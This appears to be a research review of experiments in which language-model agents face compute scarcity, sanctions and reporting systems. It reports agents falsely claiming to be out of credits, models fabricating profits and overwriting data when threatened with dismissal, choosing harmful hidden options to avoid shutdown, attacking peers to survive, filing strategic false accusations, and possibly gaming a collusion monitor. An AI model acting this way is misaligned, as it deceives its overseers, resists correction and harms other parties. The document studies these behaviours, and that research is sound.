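In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) charged agents energy for every token they generated. Five agents, each running on a different small open model, shared a simulated economy for 30 rounds. In each round, the agents recommended actions to one another, and then each chose to attempt a job, give energy to another agent or stay idle. The jobs were multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, and agents that solved the same one split the reward. An agent whose energy reached zero stopped until another agent gave it some.

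Each call to a model cost

C = kTS^α,

where T is the number of tokens generated, S is the size of the model (roughly its parameters in billions), k = 0.015 and α = 0.5. The cost therefore rises with the square root of the size. For 1,000 tokens, a model of size 4 pays 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 units, and a model of size 9 pays 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45. One hard job pays for about 27,000 tokens from the smaller model but only 18,000 from the larger.

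The researchers ran each version of the economy with five different sets of jobs. They prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the group's total in the cooperative condition. The spending and earnings below come from the competitive condition.

| Model | Size | Energy spent per round | Energy earned per unit spent | Rounds active (competitive) | Rounds active (cooperative) |
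|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 127 | 1.39 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 104 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 140 | 1.42 | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 330 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 451 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

The two larger models ran out in every run, whether the agents were competing or cooperating. Competing agents never donated, but cooperating agents gave the two larger models 59 donations over the five runs, mostly to revive them. Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out itself in two of the five runs. The donations were also a poor investment, because the revived models still earned less than half of what they spent. On a platform that cuts an agent's compute as a sanction, similar donations could undo the cut.

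Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage a job for 10 units, so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only when competing. The others may have avoided sabotage because it used up their action for the round, leaving them no chance to earn. Competing agents were more likely than cooperating ones to recommend the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

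Another version set α to zero, which removed the extra charge for model size. No agent ran out, and none donated. But this also lowered the price of a thousand tokens to 15 units for every model, from 30 for the smallest and 45 for the largest, so either equal prices or lower prices could have kept the larger models going.

When competing, the agents used about as many tokens at the high price as at the low one, even though their prompts stated the price and even when this shut them down. Dividing the energy each model spent by its price per token gives the tokens it used. Qwen3.5-9B used about 10,000 tokens a round at the high price and 10,200 at the low one, and Gemma4-E4B used about 4,200 and 4,400. For the other three models, use changed by no more than 6%. Models this small may be bad at controlling the length of their reasoning, and stronger ones might do better.

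### Why the same cut costs agents different amounts

Qwen3.5-9B uses 50% more energy per token than Gemma4-E4B and more than twice as many tokens. If a host punished every offender by capping its energy at 150 units a round, the cap would not affect the three small models in an average round, but it would leave Qwen3.5-9B with a third of the energy it normally uses.

A single fine of 450 units is unequal in a different way. It equals what Qwen3.5-9B spends on one round of thinking and what Gemma4-E4B spends on three and a half. But Gemma4-E4B earns about 50 units a round more than it spends, so it can make up the loss in nine rounds, while Qwen3.5-9B loses energy every round and can never make it up. A host that wants similar penalties for similar offences would have to consider what each agent normally spends and earns, and stop operators from inflating that spending beforehand.

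An agent on a reduced budget might save tokens by talking less. When Hansen and colleagues removed the round of recommendations, Qwen3-8B used up its budget in only one of five competitive runs instead of all five. But the number of times agents picked the same job rose from about 13 to 21 per run. A compute cut in the warehouse could also lead to more clashes over slots if agents negotiated less to save tokens.

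### Whether running out has to matter

The agents in the Energy Society had instructions to stay active, so they might have been following those rather than responding to the threat of running out of energy. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested the two explanations separately. Six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models started with 38 units of energy. Each paid 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and stopped permanently at zero. They could earn 14 to 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but only three puzzles were available each day. In the 12 main runs, agents made about 23 calls a day, which cost them 1.9 units. Most of their spending therefore went to the fixed daily charge, which they could not reduce by making fewer calls.

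In four runs, the researchers deleted the sentence that told agents to survive. Agents rescued one another about as often as in matching runs, with 14 donations that kept a recipient going, compared with 12. In four other runs, energy was still displayed but running out had no effect. Total donations fell from 41 to 1, and rescues from 12 to none. But agents kept competing for the puzzles and made 36 promises about who would get them.

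The real consequence seems to have mattered far more than the wording. But nearly all of the fall in donations came from two runs with GPT models, since the DeepSeek agents had hardly donated before. The result also concerns helping others, and an agent might guard its own supply differently.

An earlier run with no paid work shows that a host has to cut the resource that limits the agents. All six agents stopped because they had used up a separate quota of model calls. They still had energy left, so taking some of it away would not have affected them.

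In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with a real budget that determined whether the agents could continue. The paper reports the agents' first income from outside the project. An agent that can earn outside income depends less on its host's allowance.

### Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent began with three ComputeCredits, which it could spend at home to recharge its energy. Energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. To earn more credits, agents presented their recent achievements every few days and voted on who deserved a grant. ComputeCredits bought simulated energy, not tokens, so a poor agent could think for as long as a rich one. The experiment therefore tests the threat of running out of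 energy, but not the effect of having less compute.

The town had rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nobody enforced them. The researchers built five versions of the town that differed only in which models the agents used.

| Models | Agents alive at the end | Share of actions that were assault, theft or arson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
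| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Violence and arson continued throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | All the agents died within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | Agents hardly coordinated and never voted |
| All four | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | Two Gemini agents committed most of the offences |

Each row describes one run, but Akkil and colleagues saw the same broad pattern when they repeated the runs. Rule-breaking did not go together with running out of credits. The Gemini agents broke the rules most often and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents rarely broke them and all died. All the towns had the same credits and decay, so the differences must come mainly from the models. The other agents in a town also seemed to affect how often an agent broke the rules. Grok agents did so in 4.6% of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed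 town.

Scarcity also gave agents a reason to lie. Some told neighbours that they had no credits and were about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed that they still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude agents committed no assault, theft or arson, yet they sent the most false pleas. The counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a plea to five neighbours counted as five messages. A host that shortens a compute cut when an agent pleads hardship should check the agent's balance first.

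### Agents that died with credits to spend

Hyland-Wood and colleagues found a more basic problem when they rebuilt this town with Grok agents. Many agents worked and earned credits, then stopped recharging, ran out of energy and died while they still had credits. The logs of the original town show the same pattern. One run ended with only three of the ten agents alive even though software had blocked every crime.

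The researchers then added warnings when energy was low and an automatic recharge at zero for any agent that still had a credit. In the next five runs with crime blocked, the town never collapsed. Because they made both changes together, their results do not show whether the warnings alone would have been enough.

These deaths matter more for deterrence than the violence does. An agent that lets its energy run out when it could have continued is unlikely to obey a norm to protect its supply. Even if the host takes away a large L in the condition (p − f)L > G, the agent acts as though L were close to zero. The agents may have lost track of their energy among dozens of other tools and tasks. If so, a host could improve deterrence with little effort by putting the remaining budget and the reason for any cut at the top of every prompt.

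### Caution and effort under pressure

Scarcity made competing agents slightly more careful in the Energy Society. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, these agents spent about 16 units less per round, and the share of hard jobs among their attempts fell from 38% to 33%. Cooperating agents attempted a few more hard jobs. Memory had a much larger effect. Competing agents with no record of earlier rounds chose hard jobs 57% of the time, probably because they could not see how often they had failed. An agent that keeps no record of its compute cuts might be just as slow to learn from them.

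The evidence that scarcity makes agents less capable is weaker. The three small models completed all 30 competitive rounds with half the jobs and still earned more than they spent. Ye and Tan capped the tokens and time an agent could use on each task, which is a better test of what it loses with less compute.

Other researchers have tested whether a promise or threat in the prompt makes a model try harder. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy. The models never received the money, and they were already close to perfect on four of the tasks.

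A direct instruction worked better. In an experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), every prompt offered the same reward, funding for a children's hospital, and some also stressed the importance of performing well. The added words improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. An operator may therefore influence its agent more by telling it to follow a norm than by telling it what it stands to lose.

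A threat meant to encourage accuracy can also lead a model to guess more often instead of admitting that it cannot tell. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested how often the model GPT-5.6 Luna gave a person an occupation that the text did not support, because the name matched a public figure's. This happened in 17.0% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 25.7% when the prompt threatened to remove annotators for low accuracy.

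### Whether scarcity leads agents to break rules

Some models attack other agents when their own energy is about to run out. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food on a grid, in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food in sight. Either could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

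These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. The simulation had no rule against attacking, so the test measures willingness to harm another agent more than willingness to break a norm. In a second test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time on both paths.

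*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared agents with scarce, moderate and abundant resources. Some models committed as many as 36 violations in a single run even when resources were abundant. Restoring an agent's full budget would not correct this kind of behaviour.

The clearest rule-breaking under threat appears in *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which had four models report a company's annual profit from its raw financial data. The models were told that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal and that their work might not be fully monitored. The company made money for two years and lost money for the next three. Every report on the profitable years was correct, but the models invented a profit in 31 of the 60 reports on the loss-making years. They also overwrote the raw data in 23 cases. Because the test compares profitable years with loss-making ones, it doesn't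 separate the effect of the threat from a more general tendency to hide bad news.

Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written scenarios in which avoiding shutdown meant harming others. They asked each model for a public choice to show users and a hidden choice to act on. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of its public choices and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed below 3% in both, though it refused to answer about a third of the time. Asking for a hidden choice may encourage a model to invent one that differs from its public choice, so these figures are weaker evidence than the altered accounts. In the accounts test, the models could edit the evidence against them, so a host that threatens to cut off compute should keep its logs where the agents cannot change them.

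## Experiments in which AI agents are punished

Agents in the Energy Society ran out of energy whether or not they had behaved well. In other experiments, agents that break a norm lose money, points or a few rounds in a market. These experiments test whether agents will punish one another and whether a punished agent changes its conduct, but not what happens when the punishment also reduces how much the agent can think.

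### Whether AI agents choose to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose one of two groups, received 20 game tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. The round then ended for one group, while members of the other received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. If everyone in this second group contributed all of their first 20 tokens, each member ended the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

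The researchers ran the games between January and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The last five models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
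| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, though the figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from a single run each. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of their decisions. One explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could impose sanctions.

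Punishment is unlikely to explain why the other models cooperated, because they rarely used it. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama-3.3-70B gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. The agents also chose their own group, so the more cooperative ones may have preferred the group with sanctions. Having sanctions available was not enough to produce full cooperation, since agents running on o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the sanctioning group but kept contributing about half their tokens.

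The gap between the two kinds of model may not have lasted. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in one-off dilemmas, and nearly all of them defected almost every time, with or without extended reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested punishment more directly by adding a punishment stage to a four-player game of ten rounds. The option to punish often sustains cooperation among people, but it brought no gain among the models at any size tested, and cooperation fell. Some agents punished the highest contributor in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of a punishment made little difference. The models were small (one had 3 billion parameters and another 32 billion), so stronger ones might choose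 their targets better.

Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer that someone else punish violations. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have, in 30 runs across three simulated environments. They proposed many penalties, but always for an administrator to impose. They never proposed that an agent give up its own resources to punish a peer. The agents in the warehouse would probably also leave enforcement to the host.

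### Penalties that agents agree on beforehand

Several of the arrangements Tewolde and colleagues tested contain some kind of penalty, although agents could not pay to punish each other. Six models played four dilemmas in every combination. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
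|---|---|
| One-off game with no additions | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of what they did before | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can play on behalf of agents | 0.70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 0.80 |

A contract works like a fine that the players accept in advance. In the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose both sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the other player 2 points. The defector then ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does.

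Records of past conduct were much less effective. Agents penalised bad conduct, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent gained little by behaving well.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and sufficiently detailed records can each sustain full cooperation among rational players. The differences in the table therefore come from how the models used these mechanisms. Penalties that took effect automatically increased cooperation more than penalties that each agent had to decide to impose. This is a reason to agree on compute cuts before the agents start work and have the host apply them.

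### A marketplace with eight sets of rules

Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* compared eight sets of rules in a simulated market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made, and a unit was worth 3 points to an agent that needed it, so agents could gain only through trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own points and told them that they had no obligation to cooperate.

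Each market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four programmed cheats at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight more at round 151. The cheats never delivered what they owed. The table gives the average points an honest agent earned.

| Rules | How they worked | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program could carry out both sides of a swap | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
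| Network rewiring | Agents could drop trading partners and seek new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warned, fined and suspended offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents could warn one another about cheats | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that broke a signed contract paid the victim 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone could see each agent's trust score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
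| Complaints court | Victims could pay to bring a case | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent could pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Costly sanctions left honest agents 43% worse off than communication alone. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, but that can't fully explain the gap. Even if nobody had punished, the market with sanctions should have done about as well as the one with communication only, yet it was already 41% behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. The agents may have wasted points on punishing each other, or traded less for fear of being punished. The result could also be partly chance, because the researchers ran each market only once.

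The complaints court failed even though a genuine victim could profit from using it. Filing a case cost 1 point. If the court found the defendant guilty, the defendant paid 5 points and the victim received 3, for a net gain of 2. If the complaint failed, the filer paid a further 2 points, for a total loss of 3. Filing was worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 60%. A real victim should have had a much better chance than that, because the court checked each case against a public ledger of trades. But agents rarely filed, which Ng and Shen attribute to the fee and the risk of a fine. A host that charges for reports to discourage false ones might also lose many true ones.

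The market with a regulator earned slightly more than the one with communication alone. The regulator acted, for example, when an agent had cheated in more than 40% of its trades over the past five rounds. The two markets earned the same in the first 50 rounds, and the regulated one moved ahead only after the cheats arrived. Fines could not deter the cheats because their program never changed, so the gain probably came from incapacitating them with three-round suspensions. Suspending an agent's compute could help in the same way even if the agent learns nothing from it.

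Mediation did best because it made cheating impossible in any swap that both agents handed to the program. It was free to use, and nobody had to accuse anyone or prove anything. Agents used it for 58% of their trades. Contracts offered some of the same protection but took several steps to arrange, and agents broke 21% of those that came due. The market with contracts had 2,717 trades, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with communication only.

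Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs and rewrote the saboteurs' prompt six times to make them more damaging. The most harmful saboteurs cited real trades and invented bad motives for them, which no ledger could disprove. They reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%, to 1,350 points, still about twice what honest agents earned under costly sanctions.

The warehouse host could mediate slot swaps between the haulier and the retailer by transferring both slots at once. That would not stop the retailer's agent from hoarding, which involves no exchange, so the host would still need a sanction for hoarding.

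### A published ladder of fines

The market experiment in *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, provides the best evidence that penalties can change what language-model agents do. Two firms sold the same two products and decided each round how much of each to make. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' output with what two independent profit-maximising firms would have produced.

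An ordinary program, with no language model in it, monitored the firms. It used only public market data, and looked for signs such as both firms changing output in the same direction at once or one firm dominating a product. When it found enough evidence, a second program moved the firm up a published ladder:

1. A warning, which cost nothing.
2. A fine of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
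3. Suspension for a fixed period, such as five rounds, during which the firm produced nothing.

Firms could also earn a credit through two rounds of healthier competition, and each credit reduced the fine by one level. Every round, each firm's prompt included the firm's status, its rival's status, and how to recover.

The researchers compared this system with a market that had no rules and with one that had only a written prohibition. The prohibition banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms, but it carried no penalty. Each version ran 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

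| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitor and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

Collusion fell in all six pairings under the monitor. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the prohibition (3.6) than without it (2.9).

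Incapacitation can't explain much of this improvement. Fines left the firms able to produce as much as before, and the system imposed only 12 suspensions in 90 runs, compared with 427 fines and 303 warnings. The firms must have changed their decisions. But the published ladder did not stop them from offending in the first place, since 81 of the 90 runs led to at least a warning. They seem to have responded mainly after the system acted against them.

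It is less clear that the firms were responding to the fines. The notices also advised them to diversify across products and told them how many more clean rounds they needed. A firm might have followed this advice even if the fine had been zero. The written prohibition gave no such feedback, and the experiment never tested the notices without the fines. The monitor also tracked the same signs of collusion the researchers used for grading, so firms could have improved their grade while colluding in some other way. Their total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines account for part of that.

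### Sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a town of ten AI agents, where sanctions had no visible effect on the agent that received nearly all of them. The agents took one turn each game hour, and four of their 39 tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings.

Study 1 tested prevention. Agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run when nothing was enforced, and 8.7 when the software signed and recorded every action but nobody used the record. Individual runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so the difference is not clear. When the software blocked all four crimes, agents committed none. Another version allowed a small quota of each crime. In one of those runs, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching, so agents may try other offences when a host blocks one.

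Study 2 compared prevention with punishment. Agents now had a reason to offend, because a punch or an act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay for work. Victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station. In one version, a report's chance of success came from Australian police statistics, such as 49% for intimidation and 7% for arson. In another, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. A proven report led to an immediate sanction, which for intimidation took 210 points from the offender.

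Agents in Study 2 rarely walked to the police station, so few offenders faced a sanction. Study 3 let agents report crimes from anywhere. The table gives totals over five runs of each version. Runs lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3. "Anchor" is the agent that committed most of the crimes.

| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against agents that had reported one |
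|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 2, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Study 2, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Study 2, crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, uncertain proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Study 3, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

In Study 3, agents reported about a third of crimes. With the signed record, 92% of these reports were proved, and the other three matched no crime. Without it, 42% were proved. There were fewer crimes with the record in four of the five pairs of runs. Study 3 had no version without enforcement, but the unenforced town in Study 2 had about 13 crimes per game day, compared with 15 in Study 3 without the record and 12 with it. There is therefore little sign that sanctions reduced crime overall.

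Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After half of all sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime within about one game hour, roughly its next turn. Only eight sanctions were followed by no further crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, too late to tell whether the agent had stopped.

One possible reason is that crime still paid. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimated the expected loss from an act of intimidation by multiplying the chance of a report, the chance of proof and the penalty:

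- With the signed record: 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69.
- With uncertain proof: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34.

Both are below the gain of 80. The penalty would outweigh the gain if agents reported more than 38% of crimes when proof is certain, or more than 78% when it is uncertain.

However, this calculation predicts the agents' behavior poorly. All ten agents stood to gain from intimidation, but nine of them seldom committed crimes. Anchor differed from those nine in its profile, which included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss, so a larger fine might not have changed its behavior.

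The other nine may have responded to the threat of punishment. In Study 2 their crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with the signed record, although very few crimes led to a sanction. Their prompts described the enforcement and, in the signed-record version, included a promise that every reported crime would be proven. That announcement may have mattered more than the sanctions. The researchers can't separate the two effects because the prompt always matched the kind of proof in use.

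Reporting crimes also made agents targets. Across the two studies, offenders committed 93 crimes, after a proven report, against agents that had reported a crime. People also retaliate against punishers, but here the victims had only filed a report, and the simulation imposed the penalty. A compute host could protect reporters by finding violations in its own log, or by suspending the offender long enough to prevent immediate retaliation.

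Blocking crimes avoids this danger and works regardless of what an agent wants. But the researchers blocked only four tools, which had no use except crime, and did not measure what honest agents might lose under stricter controls. Their results on punishment are also narrow, since they used one model and a few short runs, did no significance tests, and had a single offender whose instructions rewarded conflict. The researchers helped design the recording system they were testing, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

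### What punished agents observed, remembered and wanted

Agents in both the market and the town could read about their penalties, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the results differ. Memory may have helped the firms, which saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes between rounds, so they could connect a fine with what they had been producing. Ye and Tan argue that sanctions on individual agents cannot apply to agents that exist for one task, and these experiments don't contradict that.

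The clearest difference is in the agents' instructions. The fine reduced the profit that the firms were instructed to maximise, whereas the sanction on Anchor reduced its Influence when its instructions were to create conflict. On this account, a compute cut would work on an agent that has a use for the compute in following its instructions, but not on one whose operator has told it to win immediately, whatever the consequences.

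The two experiments differ in other ways that could also explain the results. The market's monitor watched every round and could take all of a firm's profit, while in the town victims reported a third of crimes and the penalty was too small to outweigh the gain. Even an agent that acted only to maximize Influence would have kept offending, so the town experiment doesn't show that an adequate penalty would fail. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite *Law in Silico*, in which language models making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they believed the punishment was more severe.

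Some agents keep offending even when it loses them what they are competing for. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma by choosing content to post, and some posts were removed for being harmful. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. Yet agents chose harmful content 63% of the time after a removal, compared with 35% after a round without one. These rates give no sign that the penalty taught agents to stop, but they don't show that removals made harmful choices more likely, because agents that often posted harmful content also had more posts removed.

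### The missing test of a compute cut

No published experiment appears to have cut an agent's compute because it broke a norm. Johnson describes rate limits, which are a similar sanction, but the simulation never applied them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tested removing agents, which ends their earnings entirely, so it can't show what a partial cut in compute would do.

*Reading the Room* (2026) tested a tight word limit on agents that had done nothing wrong. A newcomer joined a community and had to work out which of its members' habits were enforced norms. The researchers capped the newcomer's answers at 200 words and gave the community some wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering a question. A newcomer that understood the norm could have followed it without writing the sonnet, but nearly all the models became much worse at both the task and following the norm.

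The cap and the wasteful habits together caused the drop, so the cap alone might do less harm. Still, the drop raises the possibility that compute cuts cause further violations. If the retailer's agent saves tokens by not checking how many slots it needs, it may reserve too many again and lose more compute. A graduated ladder would make this worse, because each cut would leave the agent less able to avoid the next one.

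The market in *Institutional AI* could be adapted to test this. Researchers could keep the monitor and the notices but replace the fines with cuts to the number of tokens a firm may use for planning. A second set of firms would receive the same notices with no penalty, and a third would lose tokens at random. If the third set colluded less, that would show that smaller budgets reduce collusion even without deterrence. Those firms might instead collude more, since a firm with too few tokens to plan may just repeat its output from the last round and so continue any existing division of the market.

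## Experiments on false accusations by AI agents

The market monitor in *Institutional AI* worked from public output figures, so no firm had to accuse another. A host judging advertisements or private messages has no such figures, and having a capable model read everything would use a lot of compute. The host could instead ask agents to report one another, but agents would then have a reason to falsely accuse their rivals.

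The main test of this is *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt. They ran three simulated competitions, each lasting 15 rounds:

- Social media marketing. Each of 16, 32 or 64 agents writes a post to promote its product. In every round 64 simulated users vote for at most one post each, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and ban deceptive claims, among other things.
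- Competing chatbots. Two agents answer the same request, and the one that more of five simulated users prefer earns a point. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.
- A fishery. Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 a round. If fewer than 100 fish are left, the fishery ends for everyone. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

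Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. Any agent could report any other. The penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing.

The researchers made bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the competitions or to reporting. They trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used one of three prompts to make the agents bad. One told the agent to win at all costs, another added a hint that reports could eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told the agent to use reports that way. The matching good agents had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

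### Why agents accused the innocent

In the simplest version, any report removed the agent it named. The fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot competitions, though nobody had trained them to. One planned to report a seller whose post "might be taking away potential customers". Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

In marketing, an agent benefits from the removal of any rival, whether or not that rival has broken a norm. With 16 agents and 64 votes a round, the average agent gets 4 votes, and removing one agent raises the average to about 4.27. In the fishery, a rival that overfishes does more damage than a careful one, so an agent gains more by reporting the real offender. The fine-tuned bad agents' reports in the fishery were mostly accurate, and the simple mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones.

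Ye and Steinhardt take this contrast as a sign that the false reports were strategic. Part of the contrast could instead reflect how common violations were in each setting. A stronger language model that read the transcripts found violations by 70% of the fishery agents and only 38% of the marketing agents, so even a careless report was more likely to be right in the fishery. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model found violations by 62% of the chatbot agents, and false reports were common there too. The chatbot agents also had a prompt that told them, in one sentence, to think about their place on the leaderboard and about reporting their last opponent. The researchers added it because agents had been reporting very little. Good agents had the same prompt and made fewer false reports, but it may have given bad agents the idea of making them.

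The agents do not seem to have calculated their gains closely. False reporting was about as common in groups of 64 marketers as in groups of 16, even though removing one marketer gives each of the others less than 0.02 extra votes a round in the larger group, compared with 0.27 in the smaller one. Agents prompted to win at all costs were even less discriminating. In the fishery, they filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents did, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

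An agent can also make a false accusation without meaning to. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it that a named man had done something very serious. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list. Models in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) refused direct requests to lie, but passed on false information that a malicious user had given them as fact. The retailer could likewise give its own agent false information to get it to accuse the haulier's agent.

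Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a third route to false accusations, in which agents misread a conflict. Three agents, unaware of one another, had instructions to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Some agents also disguised harmful code as another agent's work, which could lead a host to punish the wrong agent.

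### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

1. Remove on report. Every report removes its target.
2. Check first. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the norms, the target's visible actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target if the checker finds a clear violation. A reporter whose claim fails loses nothing and can try again.
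3. Remove false reporters. The check is the same, but if the checker rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that made it.
4. Weight by reputation. The platform runs a check only when reports from sufficiently reliable agents have built up against a target.
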